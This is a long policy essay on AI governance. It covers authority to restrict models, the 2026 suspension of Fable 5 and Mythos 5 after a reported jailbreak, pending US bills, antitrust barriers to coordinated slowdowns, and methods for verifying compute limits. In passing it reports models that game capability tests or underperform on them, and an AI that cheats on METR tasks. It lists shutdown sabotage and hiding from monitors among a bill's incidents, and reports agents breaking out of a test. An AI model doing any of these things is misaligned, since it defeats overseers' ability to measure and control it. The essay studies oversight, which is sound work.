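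If a high score triggers a restriction, developers have an incentive to score low. They could train the model to fail the tested tasks or run it with poor tools. Because METR's usual scoring counts cheating as failure, they could also leave a habit of cheating uncorrected. For GPT-5.6 Sol, counting cheating as failure instead of success reduced the estimate from over 270 hours to 11.3 hours. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* gives the higher figure as nearly seven working weeks.

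Testers can make it harder for a developer to hide signals by keeping tasks secret, replacing them often and choosing the tools themselves. If several signals must agree, a developer can block the restriction by hiding one. If any one signal is enough, the developer has to hide them all, but false alarms become more common. A reasonable compromise is to let any one signal trigger more testing, but to require several to agree before an expensive response, including at least one that the developer doesn't control.

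Suppose that developers train half of the dangerous models that would fail the test to pass it. The test in the example would then catch 45 percent of dangerous models instead of 90, and a model that passed would have a 1.2 percent chance of being dangerous instead of 0.2. An official who thinks a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm would restrict any model with more than a 1 percent chance of being dangerous, so this official would have to keep restricting every model that passed, including those of developers who had tested honestly.

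## Who has the authority to order a restriction

The officials in these examples have the power to restrict a model. No US law clearly gives any real official that power over training, and people who want to create it disagree about who should hold it. The main candidates have different strengths:

| Who decides | Information | Speed | Independence | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company executives | The fullest | Hours | None | None for outsiders |
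| Company board | What executives pass on | Days | Limited, since directors serve the company | Shareholders can replace directors |
| Outside auditor | What its contract lets it see | Days to weeks | Partial, since it needs access | Whatever the contract provides |
| Specialized agency | What the law lets it demand, from several companies | Weeks, or days in an emergency | Good if the law protects its officials | Agency review, then courts |
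| Head of government | Briefings, including secret intelligence | Hours | Free of the companies but not of politics | Courts, which often defer on national security |
| International body | What states and inspectors report | Slow, unless one officer can act alone | Free of any one company, less so of powerful members | Usually none for companies |
| Automatic rule | Only the measurement named in the rule | Immediate | High, though whoever writes the test has power | Companies can dispute the measurement |

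These ratings are rough, because a badly funded agency may be slower and less informed than a good auditor. But the people who know most about a model are generally the least independent. A board is meant to correct for this, but it may have less power than it appears to. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, citing only a lack of candor. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. A board that stopped a profitable training run could face a similar staff revolt.

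Governments have the legal force that boards and auditors lack. So far a government has stopped access to a frontier model once.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released one model in two versions. Fable 5, the public version, had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of organizations working on defensive security could use it. Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, a way of prompting Fable 5 that got around its safeguards. Amazon's security team reportedly brought the jailbreak to the White House (InfoQ, 2026).

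At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It barred the company from giving any foreign national, anywhere, access to either model without a license, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick gave no reason but threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to Bloomberg's report on the letter, carried in News Times (2026). Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Spencer Fane. The company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

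Lutnick relied on two provisions of export control law, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*. A section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security, and a Commerce regulation allows the department to require licenses for exports that might serve a foreign military's intelligence services. Commerce can impose such a requirement by privately "informing" a single company. Just Security explains that Commerce has done this fairly regularly to control sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

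The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) thought the models' reported hacking abilities gave the military-intelligence concern some factual basis. But the regulation ties that concern to specific countries, such as China and Russia, and the firm found no precedent for using it against all foreigners. Harvard Law Review raised another unsettled question about the order, which is whether a company "exports" anything when its model answers a prompt from abroad. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, arguing in part that the government had exceeded its authority.

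The order seems to have needed the agreement of only a few officials. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce bureau in charge of export controls, told a House committee that the order had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one. So nobody outside Commerce had a formal opportunity to ask whether the evidence was good enough.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that on the day of the order, the company had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. Anthropic later reviewed Amazon's report with the government. The technique had led Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every model the company tested could write the same demonstration, including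 Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its much weaker models.

If that is right, the order was a false alarm, because it removed only capabilities that an attacker could get elsewhere. But the account comes from Anthropic, which lost its product, and Lutnick's letter contains no evidence to weigh against it. Anthropic adds that CAISI, the government's own testing center, examined the safeguards in place before and after the order and found both sets extraordinarily strong.

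The government let some US organizations use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted all the controls on June 30, after 18 days. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a small AI system that screens requests, which blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time. The classifier also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

Anthropic had promised much more than this repair. It would give officials earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, assign staff to work with government testers, and provide computing power for government research. DW, citing Reuters, describes a letter in which Lutnick wrote that he had lifted the restrictions after Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks and to cooperate with the government. According to Bove (2026), he said publicly that the two weeks of work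 had ensured Fable's "alignment" with US interests.

The suspension shows how quickly a government can act, and how much an official can gain when an order doesn't state the conditions for lifting it. Anthropic could not know what would satisfy Lutnick, so it had reason to offer more than a fix. Some of what it offered may well make later models safer. But an official could use the same leverage to obtain concessions unrelated to safety.

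Nolan reported that officials also made OpenAI postpone the full rollout of GPT-5.6 that summer. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes a licensing bill as in effect formalizing the administration's current approach, under which companies wait for approval before they release a model. The United States may therefore already have a licensing system, even though Congress has not passed one. It covers only releases, though, and the June letter did not restrict training.

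### Powers that governments already have

Ten days before Lutnick's letter, Trump had signed an executive order that seemed to rule out such a step. It told agencies to set up a voluntary framework in which developers give the government access to a frontier model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. The order states that the framework does not authorize mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The order limits only its own framework and Lutnick used a different law, so the two do not formally conflict, but a company that relied on the order would have had no warning of the letter.

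September's White House Accord on Super Intelligence is voluntary as well. It asks companies for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported. None of these has the legal power to stop a training run. The White House's "SI Force" has since given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors, according to Hashim and colleagues. A company could legally miss that deadline, but after June it might fear the administration's response. Amodei welcomed the accord but still wants a law, because he thinks one company backing out of its promises would be enough to endanger the public, InfoCom reports.

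The European Commission has clearer powers. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents and test a model itself or through independent experts. If it finds a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk, it can tell the developer to reduce that risk. It can also tell a developer to restrict a model's availability in Europe, withdraw it or recall it. A developer that doesn't comply faces a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

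The Commission thus has a written procedure made for AI models, which Lutnick lacked. But it has less power over frontier AI development, since most leading developers are American or Chinese. An American company could obey a withdrawal order by leaving the European market and keep training at home.

### What Congress might add

Representative Ted Lieu's *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would create an emergency power over finished models. Companies would have to be technically able to stop running a model, cut off its users and shut it down. If the Secretary of Homeland Security determined that a "covered incident" had happened, the secretary could order proportionate action after consulting the Commerce secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. The bill lists four kinds of incident:

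- The AI sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It does something its developer or operator didn't intend that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
- It conceals an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend, for instance by getting unauthorized access to its own weights.

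The bill covers models whose training compute would cost more than $100 million at market prices, and companies that earned at least $500 million from such technology the year before. A company that violated an order could pay up to $20 million a day. At the maximum rate, the smallest company covered would owe a year's revenue from the technology after 25 days.

Lieu's bill would not have authorized the June suspension, because a reported jailbreak is not on its list of incidents. It might not have covered the Hugging Face attack either. The bill excludes anything that happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's agents were taking a test when they broke out. Government lawyers could argue that the agents had left the test when they entered another company's systems, but the text, drafted on July 13, is unclear on this. The bill also defines a covered company by the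 technology it makes available to others, and most of the agents ran a research model that OpenAI had not offered to customers. Congress could fix both gaps with a few words. As it stands, the bill would produce few false alarms, but officials would usually have to wait until something had gone wrong.

The American AI Security Act, which Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on November 10, would apply earlier. Developers would have to show their models to the National Security Agency before releasing them or deploying them after a substantial change. The agency would have 30 days, extendable by 30 more, to look for abilities that could help with serious cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Developers could generally deploy a model only after following the agency's recommendations.

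The two bills treat missed deadlines in opposite ways. If the NSA misses its deadline, the developer may deploy. If Homeland Security doesn't answer a company's request to reconsider an order within five days, the request fails and the order stands. Both defaults make sense. A routine review that could last forever would become a ban, while an emergency order that lapsed because of a slow official might restart a model that had just killed people. But an understaffed reviewer would miss deadlines and let dangerous models through, so it needs money for testers as much as it needs the power to block deployment.

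Three further proposals would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models: Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, a draft SAFE AI Act from a bipartisan group of three House members, and Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act. MONITOR goes furthest, requiring approval before each release. Unlike the draft Stan (2026) described in September in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, none of the three would override stricter state laws. States could therefore also have authority to restrict models, and a developer might need to meet both state and federal requirements.

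The Democrats' new majorities make a vote more likely but do not guarantee a law. Lau and colleagues count at least 259 Democrats in the House and 56 in the Senate. If every member voted, overriding a veto would take 290 and 67 votes, so supporters would need at least 31 House Republicans and 11 Senate Republicans. Signing a law would also limit Trump's freedom of action, since his administration can already hold up releases without following a procedure that Congress wrote.

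### How much an administrative process can settle

In June Anthropic objected to how the government had used its power, but in the same statement it supported giving the government the power to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". In November Amodei proposed his own process, covering internal training as well as releases, to prevent "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". That phrase also fits Anthropic's account of how the government had treated it.

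In his outline, companies would assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies or licensed testers would then examine the models. According to InfoCom, states could set stricter rules, and a company that followed every rule would still be liable for harm. A reviewing official would at least start with evidence rather than a rival's report.

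Lifland is right that disputed judgment calls would remain, because no procedure can settle how much danger is too much. But a procedure can narrow the disagreement. Suppose a law had required Commerce to show that Fable 5 gave attackers something they couldn't already get from models on sale. Anthropic and CAISI could then have run the same prompts on other models and argued about the results. How much extra help was too much would still have been a judgment call, but officials would have had to make it.

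This works much less well for training, where officials have only a forecast and a company could dispute every step of it in court. Congress could therefore give officials discretion over releases and internal deployment, where they can test the model, and set standing limits, such as waiting periods or compute caps, on earlier work.

### Guarding against political misuse

A government that can stop a model can use that power to punish a company that criticized it or to help one owned by a friend. The public evidence doesn't establish that Lutnick had such a motive. David Sacks, then advising the White House, wrote that the administration wanted the problem fixed and Fable back in general release as soon as possible. But if Anthropic's tests were right, several rival models could do what Fable 5 had done, and no one has reported that their makers received such an order. Without published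 reasons, an outsider can't tell whether officials singled out Fable because its underlying model was unusually strong, because Amazon reported it, or because of who made it.

Requiring reasons is therefore the most useful safeguard. Officials could publish the kind of harm they feared, the test they used and the result that would end the restriction, and show the rest, including the jailbreak itself, to a judge in private. They should also have to explain why they did not restrict similar models. Lieu's bill requires a report to Congress on each order, but it falls short because it sets no deadline for the report and doesn't require publication.

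Time limits address a different problem. An official who lifts a restriction on a model can be blamed if the model later does harm, which is a reason to leave the restriction in place. An order that lapses unless someone renews it removes part of that pressure. American federal courts already use such limits in emergencies. A judge can issue a restraining order without hearing the other side, but it expires within 14 days, and the judge can normally extend it only once, for the same length of time.

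Under the same rule for AI, one official could stop a model for 14 days, and only an independent panel that had heard from the developer could extend the stop. The June suspension would have reached such a panel before it ended. A developer might try to stall until the order expired, so any time it spends withholding evidence should not count toward the 14 days. Renewal can also become routine. American presidents have renewed the national emergency over Iran, declared in November 1979, every year for more than four decades. To renew an order, the panel should therefore have to find that the danger still exists, not merely that nothing has changed.

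Judicial review is of limited help during an emergency. Under Lieu's bill, a company has 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider and 60 days to go to a federal appeals court in Washington. The secretary who issued the order decides the request for reconsideration, and the order stays in force in the meantime. A court would rarely finish such a case in 18 days. Judicial review would mainly affect later orders, because officials who expect a judge to read their evidence have a reason to collect it before issuing an order.

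Export control law largely lacks even this discipline. The Export Control Reform Act exempts most of the Commerce Department's actions under it from the Administrative Procedure Act, which normally lets courts strike down arbitrary agency decisions. Companies can still argue that an order violates the Constitution or exceeds the department's legal authority, but those cases are harder to win. This is a strong reason for Congress to create a separate power for AI, however often it wants officials to use that power.

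These safeguards all protect a company from an undeserved restriction, but they don't stop an official from sparing a dangerous model as a favor to its developer. The company won't appeal, and since *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985) American courts have generally refused to review an agency's decision not to enforce a law. A better check would be to let embedded evaluators formally recommend a restriction and to require the agency to answer in writing, within days, if it declines.

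### Why companies can't simply decide together

If officials can't be trusted with the power, or won't use it, the leading companies could agree among themselves to slow down. US antitrust law makes this risky. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and judges are harshest on rivals who agree to produce less. A promise by five companies not to train models above a certain capability looks a lot like an agreement to produce less. Executives can in principle go to prison for up to ten years, although prosecutors reserve criminal charges for clear-cut cartels. Private lawsuits are the more realistic danger, because plaintiffs can collect three times their losses.

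The companies would argue that competition makes AI unsafe. The Supreme Court rejected an argument of this form in 1978, in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*. The society had barred its members from competing on price, on the theory that low bids lead to dangerous buildings. The Court held that competitors can't defend a restraint by arguing that competition itself is harmful, though Congress can change the law if it thinks so.

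Some forms of cooperation carry much less legal risk. Companies may generally lobby together for a legal limit, and sharing test methods or warnings about incidents is easier to defend than a joint ceiling on capabilities. Each company may also slow down on its own, even if it expects the others to follow, as long as they haven't agreed to do so. For example, neither company needed a contract when Altman publicly matched Amodei's promise to host embedded evaluators. But a company that slows down alone bears the loss if nobody follows, so this approach works best for commitments that a company can keep alone without losing much.

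Holland & Knight found that existing antitrust exemptions fall short. The Justice Department can write a letter saying that it doesn't intend to sue, but the letter doesn't bind states or private plaintiffs. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act reduces the damages that joint research projects risk, so it poorly suits an agreement to do less research. Section 708 of the Defense Production Act comes closer. It lets the president sponsor voluntary agreements among competitors for national defense and gives those who follow them a defense against antitrust claims. The government used it in 2020 to coordinate pandemic medical supplies. Using it to restrict AI would require arguing that slowing AI serves national defense, and the president could decline to sponsor any agreement.

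An antitrust exemption for this purpose would have to cover limits on training, research compute and the use of new models, and protect the companies from private and state lawsuits as well as federal ones. It should exclude agreements on prices, wages or the division of customers, so that companies can't hide an ordinary cartel behind a safety agreement. A government official should attend the meetings, smaller developers should be able to object, and the exemption should expire unless Congress renews it. Companies would need no exemption to follow a legal order to slow down, because obeying a valid law isn't conspiring with rivals.

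## How compliance is checked and enforced

A company can ignore a limit that nobody checks, whether the limit comes from a law, an emergency order or a treaty. How hard the checking is depends on what the limit covers:

| Limit on | What an inspector has to establish | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Chips owned | How many chips exist and where they are | Companies already own millions of them |
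| Size of training runs | How many operations went into each model | Only the owner knows what its chips were doing |
| Use of a new model in research | Which model did which work, and why | The same model does both permitted and forbidden work |
| Research itself | That nobody is testing forbidden ideas | Many experiments need very few chips |

A waiting period is harder to check than chips or big training runs, which leave physical traces, because compliance depends on what the newest model is used for. By mid-August 2026, the median researcher at OpenAI, ranked by use of AI agents, was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at customer prices, and the researcher at the 90th percentile was using more than $7,000 worth. Under a waiting period, an inspector would have to establish that the newest model did none of this work, apart from testing and safety research. Counting operations can't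 establish that, because chips do the same kind of arithmetic whatever the work is for.

Banned research is even harder to find. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a finding that developers produced about half of the algorithmic innovations behind two leading models using less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. The MIRI draft leaves clusters of that size unmonitored. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so secret researchers would eventually need to test theirs on a large cluster, which inspectors are much more likely to notice.

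The main methods of checking differ in how much they expose:

| Method | What it detects | What the inspector learns | Does it exist today? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry and counts | Chips missing from declared sites | Who owns how many chips, and where | The technique does, but nobody keeps a full registry |
| Data center inspections | Chips that someone has moved, added or rewired | Equipment and layout | Yes, for ordinary visits |
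| Recording and re-running work | Jobs that differ from the declared ones | Code and data, unless a trusted machine does the checking | Not in a form that would stop a government from cheating |
| Limits built into chips | Work beyond an approved amount, which they can also block | Possibly only totals | Weak versions could be ready within a year, strong ones in several |
| Interviews and informants | Secret projects and false declarations | Whatever people know, including trade secrets | Yes |

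### Counting chips and visiting data centers

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a low-tech way to track chips. Each country declares its data centers and lists the chips in them in a registry. Inspectors visit, pick chips at random from the registry and look for them. Cameras show whether anyone moves chips between visits, and owners update the registry when they sell chips.

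Checking a random sample keeps the work manageable. If 5 percent of the listed chips are missing, an inspector who looks for 60 chosen at random has about a 95 percent chance of finding that at least one is missing (1 − 0.95⁶⁰), whether the list has ten thousand entries or a million. Detecting a 1 percent shortfall with the same confidence takes about 300 checks.

New chips are easier to track than old ones. Fewer than 20 facilities make the most advanced chips, three companies make the fast memory these chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print their finest circuits.

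US export controls offer a chance to practice checking compliance. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) covers video inspections, walkthroughs in which a remote auditor directs the person holding the camera, and short-notice requests to send chips back. It rates the video methods as relatively established and return requests as new.

None of this finds chips that an owner never declared. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements and divides compliance checking into monitoring declared chips, adding new chips to the monitoring, and finding hidden ones. It concludes that as algorithms improve and a violation takes fewer chips, the search for hidden chips will fail first because small facilities look like ordinary buildings. The proposals also focus less on this search than on monitoring declared chips.

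The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but has identified the buildings that house them for only 15 percent. Epoch used public sources and looked only for large sites, so governments with intelligence agencies should do better. If they also track every new chip, they need to find the existing hidden chips only once, when the agreement begins.

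*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection of data centers as deployable now, though it takes a lot of labor and can't monitor a site continuously. The paper also describes a much stricter standard, with short-notice visits, destructive tests on sample hardware and constant monitoring for deception. The researchers who proposed that standard say it isn't yet feasible. The "deployable now" rating therefore applies to inspections that would keep a mostly honest company compliant, and much less to ones that would catch a determined government.

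A visitor can also check the wiring. Training spread over many chips needs fast connections between them, while answering customers' questions can be done over much slower ones. Scher and Thiergart suggest letting perhaps 128 chips communicate quickly with each other but only slowly with anything outside the group. That would take only minor changes to existing equipment. But researchers keep finding ways to train over slower connections, so this limit will probably become less effective.

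### Checking what the chips did

An inspector who knows where the chips are still has to find out what they have been doing. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, and Scher and Thiergart describe parts of a procedure that would go roughly like this:

1. The company logs every job, with its code and data and the chip-hours it used.
2. Devices on the network record random samples of the data going into and out of the chips.
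3. The company hands over a digital fingerprint of its records, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered them.
4. The inspector picks some jobs, re-runs them on a computer that both sides trust, and compares the results with the recorded samples.
5. The inspector adds up the chip-hours that remain unexplained and works out whether they would be enough for a prohibited run.

The final step requires nearly complete records. Suppose records account for 95 percent of the chip-hours each month at a data center with 10,000 H100s. The other 5 percent is 360,000 chip-hours, enough for about 6.5 × 10²³ operations at half the chips' peak speed. That is below the MIRI draft's limit of 10²⁴ operations, but the unexplained chip-hours from two months would exceed it.

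The trusted computer is the hardest part to supply, because whoever controls it could copy the company's code and data. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to carry out the recording stage without trusted hardware.

Even a perfect version of this procedure would show only that a company ran the jobs it declared. If the company honestly declared an experiment as safety research, the re-run would match whether or not the experiment also made models more capable, so someone would still have to read the work and judge it.

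### Limits built into chips

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button" that is meant to make violations impossible rather than catch them afterward. It combines limits inside chips with supply chain tracking and legal controls on production and export. The paper compares this system to income tax, where a law sets the rate, employers withhold the money before workers receive it, and auditors check the returns later. A chip that stops at its limit corresponds to the withholding step.

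| Limit | How it works | Research still needed | Resistance to tampering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline licensing | The chip stops or slows down after a set number of operations until an authority renews its license | Up to a year | Low |
| Fixed sets | Chips can communicate quickly only within a small group | Under a year | Medium |
| Sealed operation caps | A second processor, sealed in with the chip, counts operations and halts the chip at the limit | Several years | High |
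| Model locking | The chip encrypts a trained model, which then runs elsewhere only with an authority's key | One to five years | High, with secure hardware |

Offline licensing suits a pause well because the authority only has to stop renewing licenses, and it works on chips without an internet connection. But the authority could also use it to shut down another country's AI industry for unrelated reasons. The United States and China would each presumably refuse to let the other control the licenses.

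A cap on each chip also doesn't measure the total size of a job spread over many chips. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) addresses this with digital receipts. Each sealed processor attaches to its results a record of the operations that produced them, and passes the record to the next processor. Adding up the receipts, back to the random numbers from which training began, gives the total number of operations used to train the finished model.

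Because algorithms keep improving, Al Ramiah and colleagues want an expert panel to lower the limit on operations whenever a model reaches a given level on broad capability tests with less compute than before. But a company could gain from doing badly on those tests too, because a low score would keep the panel from lowering the limit.

In 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test one kind of sealed processor in less than two years and then add it to existing chips. As of 2026, the Institute for Progress doesn't consider any of these technologies mature.

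### Finding forbidden research

Of the 28 mechanisms Scher lists, 8 are aimed at secret projects, 12 at organizations that declare themselves, 5 at the use of declared chips, and 3 at keeping dangerous models and methods from spreading. He considers informants and ordinary intelligence work the most promising ways to find secret projects.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission already rewards informants with 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. For an AI agreement, Scher would add anonymous reporting channels and perhaps asylum for an informant's family. Inspectors could also interview researchers, with an official from the researcher's own country watching for misconduct. The Chemical Weapons Convention already allows inspectors to question staff at the sites they visit.

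That convention also lets a member demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, which has no right to refuse. No country has ever used this power. A similar clause would be easy to draft for an AI treaty, but nobody knows whether governments would invoke it against a major power.

For declared companies, Scher prefers automated review. An AI system would read the code, experiment logs and research documents, and report only violations to inspectors, such as code that uses a new training algorithm. Inspectors would have to be sure that the AI saw everything and that nobody had tricked it. They could also use automated review for training runs on large monitored clusters, where researchers working in secret might try to use a method they had developed elsewhere.

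A similar review could enforce a waiting period. The company would log every request to its new model, and the reviewer would search the logs for training code or experiment designs. This is easier than a general search for forbidden research because the reviewer knows which model to watch. The review works only if the company can't run an unlogged copy of the model.

Scher guesses that making frontier research illegal would by itself reduce it to 1 to 10 percent of its earlier level, though he calls the figure speculative. He also acknowledges that governments could abuse some enforcement tools, including sting operations and software that monitors employees, to suppress legitimate research or political opponents. Relying on informants carries little of that risk, but informants may become less useful as AI takes over research, because a secret project with few human staff has few people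 who could report it.

### Whether existing methods are good enough

People who want a slowdown disagree about whether governments could verify compliance with one today. *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, argues that they could, using "whole-lab inspection". American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's AI companies. They could walk around offices and data centers, question staff, and read internal messages, code and records of chip use, but could not change anything. The companies already collect most of this information for their own purposes.

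This may be the only method now available for checking compliance with a waiting period or a ban on certain research, because inspectors could read what people were working on. It would also expose nearly everything a company knows. The commentary argues that these secrets are already leaking, since employees change jobs and spies can bribe staff or break into networks.

The Institute for Progress thinks governments will need ways to verify compliance without exposing secrets. By its optimistic count, barely 50 people worldwide work on the technical side of verification. It warns that without better tools, the parties could verify only crude restrictions, such as shutting down data centers, so a plan to pace AI development would become a pause. It wants government and industry to form a consortium that would build a fully verifiable data center and run contests with prizes for teams that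 cheat on mock agreements without being caught.

The two sides mostly agree about the technology, since Scher and Thiergart also found that generous access can often substitute for missing tools. The dispute is about what governments would accept, and AI Frontiers' own historical example, that American and Russian inspectors counted warheads at each other's bases, counts against it. Counting a warhead doesn't require seeing its design, and the New START treaty let the host put a cover over it. Reading a company's code and messages is more like asking for the blueprints. The claim that secrets leak anyway doesn't fully answer this objection, because a spy gets only some of the secrets that an inspector with full access could get.

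Whole-lab inspection makes much more sense within one country, because the government would be inspecting its own companies. Embedded evaluators at Anthropic already have some of this access. An American law on waiting periods could therefore begin with human inspectors, without waiting for new chips. An agreement with China could start by counting chips and add closer checks as the tools improve.

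### The standard for nuclear inspections

Nobody has yet decided how thorough AI inspections need to be. Nuclear inspectors have worked with explicit targets for decades. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries don't divert civilian nuclear material into weapons, uses three kinds of number:

| Target | Nuclear safeguards | Nearest equivalent for AI |
|---|---|---|
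| Quantity that matters | 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium | Enough computing power for a prohibited training run |
| Time allowed for detection | One month for material ready for use in a bomb, three months for such material in spent fuel, a year for low-enriched uranium | Less time than a secret program needs to change who is ahead |
| Chance of detection | Traditionally about 90 percent for the most sensitive material, with at most about 5 percent false alarms | No agreed figure |

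The time limits roughly match how long a country would need to turn each material into a weapon. An AI agreement could set limits the same way, but it would have to keep revising the quantity because, unlike the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb, the computing power needed for a given AI capability keeps falling as algorithms improve.

The IAEA's history also supports Koopmanschap and Barten's worry about hidden sites. Before the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors regularly checked the nuclear material Iraq had declared and found it in order. Meanwhile, Iraq was running a secret weapons program, some of it at the complex the inspectors visited. Member states later gave the agency wider powers to look for undeclared activity, but only in countries that agree to them.

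### How much time an agreement leaves to respond

The economist Li Gan has modeled how the time to respond to cheating changes during a pause. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, considers two countries, a leader and a follower six months behind. The follower improves in two ways:

follower's speed = a × e^(γt) × φ + δ × (leader's capability − follower's capability)

The first part is the follower's own research, which starts at speed a and grows at rate γ as the country adds chips. φ also rises as better models make research more productive. The second part is copying, which closes a share δ of the gap each month. In Gan's main case, δ is 10.6 percent and copying accounts for 81 percent of the follower's progress at first. Compute doubles every six months, but the follower's research capacity doubles only every year because extra chips bring diminishing returns.

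If the leader stops, copying slows down as the gap closes, so the follower takes longer than six months to catch up. For a gap G and a constant research speed a, the time is:

catch-up time = ln(1 + δG ÷ a) ÷ δ

With Gan's starting numbers, this gives about 16 months. The follower's research also speeds up, which shortens the time to 12 months. Gan chose his inputs to match the AI Futures Project's 12-month figure, so it isn't a finding.

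The finding concerns a pause that both countries join. Their capabilities stay where they are, but both go on adding chips. After two years the follower can do research four times as fast as at the start, and the gap it has to close is the same size. If it begins to cheat then, it catches up much sooner:

| Month in which the follower starts cheating | Time it needs to catch up | Detection rate needed to deter it, per month | Would both countries pay for that? |
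|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 months | 0.0319 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 months | 0.0445 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 months | 0.0539 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 months | 0.0667 | No |

The detection rate comes from comparing what each choice is worth to a country. Gan gives cooperation a value of 2.5, successful cheating 3.2 and an open race 1.0. If inspectors catch the follower in time, the leader restarts and both are back in the race. At a detection rate of m per month, the chance of catching a secret program within w months is 1 − e^(−mw). Cheating therefore stops paying when:

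m ≥ ln((3.2 − 1.0) ÷ (2.5 − 1.0)) ÷ w = 0.383 ÷ w

Each country gains 1.5 from cooperating instead of racing but loses 27 × m to monitoring, so neither will accept an m above about 0.0556. The agreement therefore needs a catch-up time of at least 6.89 months. The follower's catch-up time drops below that at month 18.9, and the five-year pause in Plan A would last more than three times that long.

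The catch-up time falls only because compute grows, so a verified freeze on the follower's compute would stop it from falling. The freeze would have to include chips that serve customers, because a government that decided to cheat could switch them to research. The production quotas in the Compute Pause Button could form part of such a freeze. Other terms would only delay the agreement's breakdown. Requiring the follower to match the leader's safety research would make cooperation worth more, and the agreement would last until month 25.5. Halving the cost of monitoring would extend it to month 31.8, near the end of the three-year pause in the example. Slow responses shorten the agreement, which would last only until month 14.8 if the leader needed a month to restart after a warning.

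Month 18.9 depends too heavily on the model's assumptions to be used as a forecast. Gan says the values he gives to survival and strategic control are not based on evidence, and doubling the cost of monitoring prevents an agreement from ever starting. The model also assumes that a follower gains a lasting advantage by passing a leader that has stopped, although in Gan's main case a leader that waited out the full three years would still reach the most advanced stage first. The general result, that a frozen gap gets easier to close as chips accumulate, depends much less on these choices.

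In Gan's model, a 32 percent chance of detection is enough to make cheating unprofitable at the start of the pause, which is far below the nuclear standard. A 90 percent chance would require a detection rate of about 0.19 per month, roughly three and a half times the most that either country would pay for. An agreement at the lower standard relies on both governments weighing the odds as Gan does, because a country that cheated anyway would go undetected about two times in three.

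### Penalties for companies

State laws mostly check whether a company keeps its own promises. Illinois recently passed SB 315, under which auditors assess whether a developer follows its own safety framework, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*. A company with a lax framework can pass the audit easily. California's SB 53 relies on disclosure and does not require audits.

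Under a federal bill that Transformer prefers, auditors licensed by CAISI would judge whether a company's precautions are adequate and recommend improvements. But Transformer reads the current text as not requiring the company to follow the recommendations.

Auditors also need a declaration to compare with what they find. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July 2026, would require developers to report confidentially to the Commerce Department on catastrophic risks from internal use of their models, and to report serious incidents within 72 hours, according to Fist and colleagues. An inspector enforcing a waiting period would need more detail, such as when the company finished training each model and who has used it since.

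A fine deters a company only if:

chance of detection × fine > gain from the violation

If breaking a waiting period is worth $1 billion to a company and inspectors have a one-in-three chance of noticing, the fine must exceed $3 billion to deter the violation. The maximum fine under SB 53 is $1 million, which a company with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in about every ten minutes. The European Union's maximum of 3 percent of turnover would be $1.5 billion for that company, which is still too little.

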